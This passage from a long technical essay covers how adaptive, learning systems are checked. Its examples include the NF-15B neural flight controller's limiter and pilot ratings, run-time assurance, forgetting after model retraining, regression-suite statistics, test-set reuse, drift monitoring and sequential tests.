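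The worst failure the team considered was a hardover, in which the network suddenly drives a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there. The pilots insisted that disengaging the network should never add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways to steady flight. Larson, Burken and colleagues found in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the monitor could not ensure this. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed just below the limit.

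They therefore added a floating limiter, which puts a moving window around the network's command. The command can change as fast as the actuators allow inside the window, but the window drifts only slowly towards the current command. Short, quick corrections and large but gradual adjustments, such as re-trimming a damaged aircraft, pass freely. A command that keeps moving quickly in one direction soon hits the edge of the window. The limiter then slows the command and stops the network from learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controls take over. With this limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

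The limiter's drift rates depended on the axis and on the type and size of the failure, which is a weakness when the damage is real. The team knew the type and size because it injected each failure itself, by computer command. An aircraft with battle damage would first have to identify the failure, and Gen-2 was attractive partly because it avoided that step.

The team also restricted where and how the aircraft could fly. It gave up an early plan to include supersonic speeds, and in 2006 the networks adapted at only one test condition, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet. When some control surfaces are frozen, the others move in unusual combinations that can overload the structure. Engineers therefore allowed only manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. They had hoped to compute the loads on board, but the model did not fit in the flight computer's memory, and Bomben and colleagues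 later judged it too inaccurate for that use.

Before Gen-2a, a later version of the controller, Larson and colleagues tested the learning software, the limiter and their connections to the aircraft against numbered "shall" statements. These conventional tests could not cover the weights that the networks would learn in flight.

### What the pilots found

The main test used a frozen left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's control in pitch and roll. With it stuck, pulling the stick produces only half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft.

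Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). A rating below 4 counts as Level 1. With no failure, both pilots rated fine tracking, the task of holding an exact position, at 2. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for fine tracking with the failure:

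| Position of the frozen stabilator | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position (trim) | A | 5, on a later flight 3 | 3 |
| Normal position (trim) | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation helped pilot A a little in one case and made the aircraft clearly worse for pilot B in two cases. In both of those cases, pilot B got into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and enlarge the swing they are meant to stop. In one of pilot A's flights, the networks did reduce unwanted roll from fore-and-aft stick movements by about 30%, and the aircraft felt less sluggish.

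The networks did better with a different failure, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch by altering the movement of its canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones. In formation flight, pilot A's rating for fine tracking improved from 3 to 2 and pilot B's from 4 to 2. In a harder task, tracking a target through a 3 g turn, pilot B found pitch slightly better but roll worse.

These ratings are weak evidence because they come from only two pilots and a handful of flights. The pilots were also learning. Pilot A rated the same failure 5 on the first encounter and 3 on a later flight, with the network off both times. Without noticing, the pilots had begun to push the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This left the networks less to improve, and may also have changed what the networks learned, because it made pitch and roll errors occur together. Bomben and colleagues suggest bringing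 in guest pilots who have not practised on milder failures.

### Why adaptation made the handling worse

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a simple model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. The oscillation came mainly from a weight that fed roll into the pitch commands. Changing another weight from −0.15 to −0.50 would have restored a normal roll response with no apparent drawback. The network never made that change because, even while the aircraft oscillated, the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, where errors are too small to change the weights.

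Burken and colleagues trace the need for such large dead zones to a design flaw. One of the networks' inputs was the output of the ordinary controller, which is computed from the same error that drives learning. As a result, e and x in the adaptation law nearly always have the same sign, so the weight tends to grow in one direction even when the errors are small. The time delay adds errors that no weight can remove, and the weight keeps growing until the aircraft oscillates, which produces more error and makes the weight grow further. The dead zones limited this growth but also blocked the correction that pilot B needed.

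The redesigned Gen-2a dropped that input and used a single, smaller dead zone for each axis. It also slowed learning during large stick movements and let weights shrink when they were not needed. With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the largest error in roll rate during banking manoeuvres was about 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without adaptation. Gen-2 had performed no better than the aircraft did without adaptation, and possibly worse. The average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with Gen-2 and 3 with Gen-2a. Practice may explain part of Gen-2a's better rating, but the smaller errors suggest that the redesign worked.

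Human engineers found the flaw only after a failed flight test. Bomben and colleagues concede that Gen-2 had needed a lot of tuning in the piloted simulator, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Tuning a controller on known failures gives limited evidence about how it will handle an unforeseen one.

### Checking the network while it learns

Researchers at West Virginia University used the F-15 project to develop checks that run alongside a learning network. They worked with the first-generation network and a flight simulator, so their results do not cover the Gen-2 networks that caused the oscillations.

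Liu and colleagues' novelty detector checks the inputs. They took 800 data points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, applied a mathematical transformation that lets the boundary follow the shape of the data, and computed the smallest sphere that encloses the transformed points. A new point counts as novel if it falls outside the sphere. Unlike statistical tests for drift, which compare whole batches of data, the detector checks each point as it arrives. They tested it on two failures, a stuck stabilator and the loss of half an aileron, and the novelty score jumped after each. The scores were higher for the lost aileron, the more severe failure.

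Stability monitors check the learning itself by computing four quantities, modelled on Lyapunov's V, that measure how far the network's internal map is from the data it should represent. All four spiked when a failure began. They fell back towards zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) after the stabilator stuck, but took longer after the aileron was lost. Until they fall, the network's output deserves little confidence. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, uses the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to settle.

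The third check, from Liu's *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (2005), gives each output a validity index, which measures confidence in that output using statistics collected during learning. The index flags outputs from regions where the network has seen little data or has fitted it badly. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues combine all three checks and use the size and duration of a novelty to distinguish brief disturbances from real failures.

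The aircraft carries a learner because unfamiliar conditions may arise, but those same conditions trigger the novelty detector. If the detector blocks all novel data, the network cannot adapt to the damage. If it lets the data through, it only warns the crew and does not protect the aircraft. The stability monitors can also miss a problem, because a network can fit its data well and still send commands that make the aircraft hard to fly.

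### Handing over to a simpler controller

The F-15 could always fall back on its conventional controls, and engineers now use this arrangement, called run-time assurance, for many learned controllers. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify flies the machine most of the time. A run-time monitor checks it and switches to a simple controller with a proven safe response before the machine reaches a dangerous state. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Because the proof does not depend on what the complex controller has learned, they do not have to repeat it after an update.

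The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a drone must never go below a certain height and is descending at 20 metres per second. The simple controller needs half a second to take over and then slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The drone drops 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the handover and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 50 metres above the minimum. Switching at the minimum would be too late, as it was with the F-15's first monitor, which acted at 6 g but let the aircraft reach 10.5 g. Switching much earlier also causes problems. The F-15's floating limiter sometimes disengaged the networks during aggressive flying, in some simulations within a few frames of their activation.

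The calculation also assumes that the simple controller still works as designed. If damage halves the drone's braking power, it needs 80 metres to brake and 90 in all, so a monitor that acts at 50 metres acts too late. This seriously limits fallback in adaptive flight control, because severe damage is the best reason to have a learner and can also make the fallback unsafe. The F-15 team met a version of this problem and did not fly with stabilator failures beyond 4 degrees, because a sudden return to the conventional controls would have jolted the aircraft too hard.

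For some newer controllers, designers train a second network to act as a safety certificate, such as a Lyapunov function for stability or a barrier function, which marks a boundary the system should never cross. If they know the machine's equations, they can try to verify the certificate formally. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) deals with machines whose equations are unknown. A monitor looks for behaviour that violates the safety property or the certificate, and a learner uses these violations to repair both networks. This can correct a faulty controller, but a long run without violations is still only test evidence.

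### Reusing a proof after the weights change

Engineers could also verify the network again after every update, if they could do it quickly enough. Verification software can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. It usually splits the range into small pieces and computes a bound on the output for each. Most of these tools assume that the weights are fixed, and a proof for a large network can take hours.

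Incremental methods reuse the pieces and bounds from the last proof. Suppose the output must never exceed 10, and the old proof bounded it at 7 on one piece and 9.8 on another. If the new weights can change the output by at most 0.5 on either piece, the bound of 7 rises to 7.5 and needs no further work. The bound of 9.8 rises to 10.3, so the software has to compute a tighter bound for that piece or split the piece further. These methods can reuse most of the old proof after a small update, but may not be able to reuse any of it after a large one.

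An incremental method accepts any update and then tries to repair the proof, whereas the safe regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set in advance how far the parameters may move. The obstacle in flight control is speed. Gen-2's weights could change every 12.5 milliseconds, so a proof would have to finish within that time, or each update would have to wait for it. The result also covers only the network. To show that the whole aircraft stays stable, engineers still need a model of how it responds to the network's commands, and damage to the aircraft makes that model wrong.

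### When nobody can define the safe range

All these methods need someone to define what is safe. The F-15 team could do this for acceleration and structural load, because pilots and metal have known limits. Handling was much harder to define, and a limiter cannot detect poor handling without a numerical measure of it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no established measure of how much unwanted roll a pilot can tolerate when pulling the stick, so they could only check whether adaptation had reduced the roll.

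Outside flight control, there may be no safe range of outputs. A sepsis score of 3 is harmless for a healthy patient but dangerous for one who is about to deteriorate, so no fixed limit on the score protects both. A hospital can cap the number of alerts per shift, but the cap does not determine which patients should be left out. Engineers can stop a coding model from deleting files outside its project, which prevents one kind of damage, but this limit would not prevent the model from writing a function that silently drops the last customer when it sorts a list.

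## Checking that an update has not lost what was learned before

The faulty sorting function breaks no limit, so the company can catch it only by testing the model on sorting again. Suppose last month's version sorted lists correctly, and the company has since retrained it on requests for database queries. Tests of database queries show whether the retraining worked, but not whether it damaged anything else. When a new version does worse at something the earlier version did well, engineers call it a regression. Researchers call it forgetting when the cause is learning something new.

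### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, but an update reduces the error only on the new data. The update can therefore overwrite parameters that the earlier tasks depend on, as *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) explains.

The delivery firm's travel-time model shows this with one parameter, w. At w = 2, the slope of the error is −1 for trip A (1 km in 3 minutes) and +4 for trip B (2 km in 2 minutes). A small increase in w would therefore improve the prediction for trip A but worsen the one for trip B, and a small decrease would do the opposite.

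When a model has millions of parameters, some update can often help the new task without harming the old one. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, look for such an update by storing some examples of every earlier task. Before each update, they multiply the slopes for the new example by the slopes for the stored ones, parameter by parameter, and add up the products. For trips A and B, the sum is −4. A negative sum means that the update would probably raise the error on the old task, so they replace it with the closest update that would not. In the travel-time model, the only such replacement is no update at all, so protecting old skills can prevent new learning.

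The method was tested on handwritten digits, which the network saw at 20 different angles, one angle after another. An ordinary network averaged 53% accuracy after one pass through each angle's images but only 43% after five, so extra practice on each angle made it worse overall. The same kind of network reached 89% when the images came in shuffled order, so it had enough capacity for all the angles and lost them because of the order. With stored examples, it reached 89% even when the angles came in sequence.

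### The accuracy table

To track forgetting, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the model on every task each time it finishes learning one. R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j after learning task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| After learning | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 94% | 92% | – |
| Task 3 | 85% | 93% | 90% |

Backward transfer is the average change on the earlier tasks since the model learned each of them. For T tasks,

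backward transfer = sum of [R(T, j) − R(j, j)] over the earlier tasks j, divided by T − 1.

The average change in the example is [(85 − 95) + (93 − 92)] / 2 = −4.5 points. An update gate that allowed an average loss of up to five points would accept this version, although it has lost ten points on task 1. Developers therefore need a separate limit on the loss for each task.

An average can also hide losses within one task, because two versions with the same accuracy can get different questions right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers question by question and counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. It also subtracts the changes that lucky guesses would produce. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, its formula estimates that guessing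 would account for right-to-wrong changes on about 2% of the questions.

### How much large models forget

Harmon and colleagues applied this count to nearly 30 combinations of a language model and a further round of training. Most showed low to moderate forgetting, and larger models generally forgot less. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems did much worse. Part of their loss came from formatting errors, such as answering with a number when the instructions asked for a letter, or putting the answer inside Python code. These models may have kept the knowledge, but a program that expects a letter would still fail.

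How much a model forgets also seems to depend on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes those that score well more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the same small language model both ways on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. The two methods reached similar scores on the new tasks. Reinforcement learning left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them much more, especially after training on mathematics. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found the same contrast in large robot models that learned several tasks in sequence.

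Suppose a model chooses among three answers to a question. Two are right and have a probability of 40% each, and the third is wrong and has a probability of 20%. Supervised training on examples that all use the first right answer might change the probabilities to 98%, 1% and 1%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both right answers might change them to 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. Both new versions are right 99% of the time, but the supervised one has moved much further from the original. Researchers measure this distance with the KL divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all answers, where p is the old probability and q the new one. It is 1.72 for the supervised version and 0.43 for the reinforcement learning version.

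Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured on the new task alone, predicts forgetting on the old ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image problem and 71% in language models. In the toy problem, they worked out which example answers would keep the distance smallest, and a model trained on those answers with supervised learning forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its use of the model's own outputs.

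A developer can compute the distance without any old test data, so it is an easy way to get an early warning. It cannot replace the tests, because it leaves 29% of the variation in forgetting in language models unexplained. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that the distance does not fully predict forgetting. It finds that reinforcement learning disturbs the model's existing internal circuits less but learns the new task more slowly.

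Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, saw similar forgetting from both methods. They compared released models that differed in data and size as well as method, so their comparison is less controlled but closer to what companies do. A developer should not assume that either method is safe. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that even short fine-tuning runs that change few parameters can cause forgetting, though a penalty on the KL divergence greatly reduced it without stopping the model from learning. Most of this evidence comes from one or a few rounds of training, whereas an adaptive system may go through hundreds.

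### Building a regression suite

A regression suite is a set of test cases for everything the system should still be able to do, and every new version has to go through it. The delivery firm's suite for its postcode reader would contain ordinary labels, labels that earlier versions misread, and a group of labels for each special skill. When the model learns to read a second alphabet, the firm adds a group of labels in that alphabet before the next update and records the model's score on them as the reference for that skill.

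The test cases must stay out of training, or the model can memorise them. An adaptive system's test cases and training data both come from daily use, so the firm has to set test parcels aside before the model trains on them. If the firm stores old examples to prevent forgetting, it cannot use the same examples as tests. Renggli and colleagues also distinguish the team that supplies the test cases and sets the requirements from the team that submits new models.

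A random sample contains too few of the rare cases that matter most. Suppose medicines make up 0.5% of parcels. A sample of 4,000 then includes about 20 of them, and if the new version misreads four, the overall score falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The firm should add several hundred medicine parcels and set a separate limit for them. Because medicines are then overrepresented, the plain average over the suite no longer estimates accuracy in daily use. To get that figure, the firm has to weight each group by its real share of parcels.

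Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend removing cases on which the two versions are unlikely to differ, because these do not help to detect a fall in average accuracy. They cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative questions. This saves money on ordinary cases, but it is a bad rule for medicine parcels, where a single unexpected failure matters.

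### How many cases it takes

Suppose the old version gets 90% of cases right, and the developer wants to notice if the new one gets only 89%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85. If each version has its own random sample, each sample needs roughly

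7.85 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 14,100 cases.

The figure is about 14,750 cases when the calculation includes the slightly larger variance at 89%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does a similar calculation for a three-point difference and suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test. A thousand is far too few here, because detecting a one-point fall takes nine times as many cases as detecting a three-point fall.

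Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general. Kübler and colleagues use McNemar's 1947 paired test, which counts only the flips, the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, flips in the two directions are equally likely. Detecting a difference in accuracy of one percentage point takes about 7.85 × flip rate / 0.01² cases, or 7,850 if 10% of cases flip and 3,900 if 5% do.

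Suppose an update changes the result on 200 of 4,000 test cases, 120 from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. A fair coin would give 120 or more heads in 200 tosses only about three times in a thousand, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With this kind of test, Kübler and colleagues clearly detected a 0.79-point fall in a language model's accuracy after a change that made the model cheaper to run.

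Some flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together, and they can change a language model's answer. Running the old version twice on the suite shows how many flips come from this noise.

The gate also needs a rule for weak evidence. If it blocks an update only after a statistically significant fall, a small test suite can let real losses through. If five of 100 cases go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the score falls five points, but the two-sided test is still not significant at the 5% level. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) instead require evidence that an update is better than the reference on at least one measure and worse by no more than a set tolerance on the others.

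### Bio-creep and the fixed reference

Some tolerance is necessary, because no finite test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. But the tolerated losses add up if the gate compares each version only with the one before it. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, a model that starts at 90% can drop to 88.5%, then to 87%, and after ten updates to 75%, without ever failing the gate. Drug researchers call the same problem bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

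A fixed reference prevents it. If every version must stay within 1.5 points of the original 90%, accuracy cannot fall below 88.5%, except through errors in the test itself. The AEGIS study, described in the next section, uses a fixed reference.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated several approval policies for a diagnostic model with a tolerance of five points. They measured the model's specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches). In one simulation, each change the developer proposed made the model 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final specificity. The results for sensitivity were almost the same.

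| Each new version must pass against | Steady decline | Improvement, then swings |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| The first version | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| All approved versions | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Under steady decline, the model lost about seven points over roughly nine approved updates when each was compared only with the last version. The second simulation shows a weakness of using a fixed reference. The first version was poor, so an update could pass even if it was much worse than the version it replaced, and the model lost a good part of what it had gained. A developer can avoid this by raising the reference whenever a version proves clearly better, and never lowering it.

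Strict policies also delay good updates. When the simulated developer simply retrained on more and more data, approving every update gave an average specificity of 0.928 over the whole run, compared with 0.858 under the strictest policy. Both policies ended at about 0.95.

The policies worked badly when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models kept shifting. The policy of comparing with all approved versions then ended at 0.632, while the original model, left unchanged, scored 0.772. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error guarantees require data from the same distribution throughout, a serious restriction for an adaptive system.

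### How a test set wears out

Labelling new test cases for every version would be impractical for a company that retrains every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding model. Reusing the same cases avoids that work, but developers can then adjust each new version to the test.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case in which the first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer adjusted the weights of irrelevant variables one at a time and kept going in any direction that passed the gate. The gate applied an ordinary significance test to each of 50 changes, using the same 100 cases every time. The probability that at least one inferior version passed was 75%. By the end, the gate's estimated AUROC gain was at least 0.02, but the true AUROC had dropped by 0.025 on average.

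One remedy is to tell the developers only whether a version passed. After 32 such results there are 2³² possible sequences of results, and Renggli and colleagues make their test set large enough to cover every one. The number of sequences enters their formula only as a logarithm, so the required size grows in proportion to the number of tests. Their tool counts the uses and raises an alarm when they reach the planned number. The developers can then use the old cases in their work, and the testers collect new ones. If the results go instead to someone outside the development team, the test set can be smaller.

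Another remedy is to make each test harder to pass. The simplest way is to divide the permitted risk of error among all possible sequences of test results, most of which never happen. Feng, Pennello and colleagues instead transfer an approved update's share of that risk to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 cases and 15 tests, where most updates were good, an average of two updates passed under the simplest correction and 5.5 under their best method, but that method required the developer to write an update plan in advance.

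In practice, reusing a test set has often done less harm than this theory suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than 100 machine learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. A common explanation is that developers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little about individual test cases.

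Allouah and Duchi show that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. In the worst case, the required test set size grows exponentially with the number of scores, until it reaches the size needed for unrestricted reuse. They attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final one. When the feedback included scores for separate tasks, the final model ranked first on the reused cases but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the feedback showed only new best overall scores, this happened in 49% of trials. These deliberate attacks used at least 2,048 submissions, which would take more than a year at five updates a day. It is still unknown how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

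This creates a conflict for regression suites, which need a separate limit for each skill. The gate can apply all the limits internally and report only an overall pass or fail. Developers then don't see the details that would help them fix a failure, so they need a second set of test cases for diagnosis.

### Testing how the system learns

A regression suite can test only a version that already exists. In 2025, Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues proposed a way to test the learning program before then, in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*. Each test checks that if the training data have a certain property, the resulting model has the property it should. A scenario first takes the program through a sequence of learning steps, giving it the right answers, then presents new situations and checks what it does.

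One test used a program that learns which devices and software a user likes to combine. In the test scenario, a user prefers to book meeting rooms by voice. The voice component disappears, the user makes do with text, and then voice becomes available again. The program returned to voice in about 90 of 100 runs. In the rest it was trying out alternatives, as it is designed to do 10% of the time, so the preference had survived the interruption.

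Another scenario exposed a fault. The user paired the room's keyboard with the room's speaker, and the phone's keyboard with the phone's speaker. When only the room's keyboard was available, the program still chose the phone's speaker in about 90 of 100 runs. It got the other ten right only because it was experimenting, so a tester who ran the scenario once would have missed the fault about one time in ten.

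The delivery firm could use the same method to check for forgetting. It would train the travel-time model on winter trips, then on summer trips, and test it on the first snowy day. If the model failed, the firm would know before any customer was affected that the learning rule itself needed changing. But experts have to invent the scenarios by hand, which Demougeot and colleagues acknowledge is laborious and does not guarantee good coverage of the situations the program will meet.

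## Monitoring a running system and deciding whether to update it

A deployed system encounters situations that nobody devised for a test, and its operators can learn from them. But the correct answers needed to judge its output often arrive late or never, and the output itself can change what the correct answer is. Operators also check the results repeatedly, which makes a false alarm much more likely than it would be with a single check.

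### Watching the inputs

Inputs are available immediately, so they are the easiest thing to monitor. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is commonly used for this and checks one input at a time. For heart rate, for example, it calculates the share of patients below each value in the reference data and in the new batch, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Whether chance could explain a gap of that size depends on the number of patients.

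In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) developed rules for retraining and monitoring medical models and tried them on a sepsis model. Their drift score is the share of 34 inputs that have changed significantly, after correcting for running 34 tests at once. A score of at least 0.30 counts as drift. To see whether the score detects a real change, they drew 100 batches of patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and 100 from a second hospital.

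| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Average score, second hospital | Second-hospital batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 100% |

The two hospitals differed by the same amount in every row, so the score depends on batch size as well as drift. If the 34 tests share a 5% risk of a false alarm and the reference sample is very large, an input counts as changed only when the gap reaches about 19 percentage points in a batch of 100, but 8.5 points is enough in a batch of 500. With batches of 100 patients, the score separated the hospitals perfectly, but no batch reached the 0.30 threshold. A lower threshold for small batches would have caught the change much sooner, which matters because an intensive care unit that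 admits five patients a day needs 100 days to fill a batch of 500.

No batch from the first hospital set off a false alarm. By the rule of three, 100 clean batches are still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3%, or somewhat more here, because the batches came from one pool of patients and were not fully independent. The score also misses changes in how inputs combine. If temperature and heart rate each keep their usual range but no longer rise together, the 34 separate tests do not detect the change.

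Input drift can be harmless. When the delivery firm's customers move farther out, a correct figure for minutes per kilometre stays correct. Harm can also occur without input drift, as with the new speed limit. In the sepsis experiment, one batch had a drift score of zero, yet the model retrained after that batch caught 70% of sepsis cases, while the previous version caught 81%. Afdideh and colleagues trace the drop to patients from the second hospital who were added to the training data one round earlier. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to investigate but does not by itself justify an update.

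### Waiting for the correct answers

Tracking a model's performance directly requires knowing the correct answers. Suppose a hospital learns each patient's outcome after 30 days and updates its model every night. By the time the hospital can score Monday's version on Monday's patients, 30 later versions have replaced it. It can test the current version on patients whose outcomes have just arrived, provided the model has not trained on them, but their data is a month old, so the hospital cannot yet score the current version on current patients.

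The first answers to arrive can also mislead. At noon, the delivery firm has actual times mainly for short trips and trips that went well, because the late drivers are still on the road. It should wait until all of a morning's trips have finished before scoring that morning's predictions.

Sometimes the correct answer for a case never becomes known. The Royal College of Radiologists, in draft guidance on monitoring AI in hospitals, recommends auditing the AI against pathology results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. It also advises departments to track how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. A disagreement does not show which of them is right, but a sudden rise in disagreements is a useful warning, and departments can detect it without waiting for patient outcomes. The radiologist's report is a weaker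 standard if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing it, because the result may have influenced the report.

Missing answers are most harmful when the AI's prediction affects which answers are missing. Suppose an AI flags 500 of 10,000 scans, and biopsies confirm cancer in 100 of them. The other 9,500 patients don't get biopsies, so the number of missed cancers is unknown. If experts re-read a random 300 of those patients' scans and find no cancer, the rate of missed cancers is below about 1%. That could still mean as many as 95 missed cancers, so the AI may have caught anywhere from 51% to 100% of all cancers. A more precise estimate requires re-reading many more scans of patients who seem healthy.

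### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A sepsis alarm is supposed to prompt treatment that prevents sepsis, so it can look less accurate when the treatment works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alarm flags 80 of them, along with 120 patients who would have stayed well, so it catches 80% of cases and 40% of its alerts are right. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80, the hospital records 60 cases, 40 of them flagged. The alarm now appears to catch 67% of cases, and only 20% of its alerts appear to be right. If treatment worked every time, the hospital would record only the 20 cases the alarm missed, and none of its alerts would appear to be right.

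More data does not remove this error. The delivery firm can safely hide the predicted time from a few drivers and customers and see what happens. The hospital could likewise withhold a random share of alerts, but one of them might have saved a life. It can instead compare deaths between wards that have the alarm and wards still without it. This shows whether the alarm helps, which matters more than its accuracy, but it takes many patients and gives little guidance on what to fix.

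The problem also arises in machines. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a metal printer in which a laser melts steel as the machine lays it down. A digital twin predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool for the next 50 time steps, and a controller uses the predictions to plan the laser's power. The controller carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one, so nobody observes what the rest of the plan would have done.

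The twin is easier to check than the sepsis alarm because laser power is one of its inputs. Engineers can enter the power the laser used and compare the prediction with what happened. A sepsis model that took the treatment as an input would allow a similar check, at least for treatments that doctors often give to similar patients.

### Looking every day

Suppose the delivery firm tests its postcode reader every day for a rise in errors, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. If nothing is wrong and the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

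1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The firm could divide the 5% among the 30 days and test each at 0.17%. But a system in service has no fixed last day, and any constant daily risk of a false alarm will eventually produce one.

A sequential test can keep the total risk below 5% however long it runs. It works like a bet against the claim that the reader misreads at most 1% of parcels. The firm starts with a capital of 1 and updates it after every parcel that staff check. A misread parcel multiplies the capital by 3, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. These factors compare how likely each result is at an error rate of 3% and at 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

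0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1,

so on average the capital neither grows nor shrinks. If the true rate is lower, it shrinks. Statisticians call such a capital a test martingale.

The firm raises the alarm when the capital reaches 20. Suppose the claim is true at 1,000 depots, and each stops betting as soon as its capital reaches 20. Their average capital is expected to be at most 1, so together they hold about 1,000 at most, and no more than about 50 of them can hold 20. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, if the claim is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

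If the error rate rises to 3%, the logarithm of the capital grows by about 0.013 per parcel on average. The capital then takes ln 20 / 0.013, or roughly 230 parcels, to reach 20, which is a little over two days if staff check 100 a day.

This test suits an adaptive system because it remains valid even if the model changes every night. As long as each new parcel has at most a 1% chance of being misread, whatever has happened before, the chance of a false alarm stays within the 5% limit. But the absence of an alarm is weak evidence about the newest version, which may have read only a few of the checked parcels.

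The firm also has to choose its bet well. If the error rate rises only to 1.5%, the capital still tends to shrink, so the alarm may never sound. Splitting the starting capital among bets on several error rates solves this but makes detection somewhat slower.

Another problem is that a long good period delays detection. After 1,000 parcels at an error rate of 1%, the capital is typically about 0.0001, and detecting a later rise to 3% takes around 930 parcels instead of 230. The firm can reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is the idea behind the CUSUM chart, a standard tool in factories. Resetting keeps detection fast, but Ville's guarantee no longer holds. A false alarm will eventually occur, and the firm can only choose the average time until it does.

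### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

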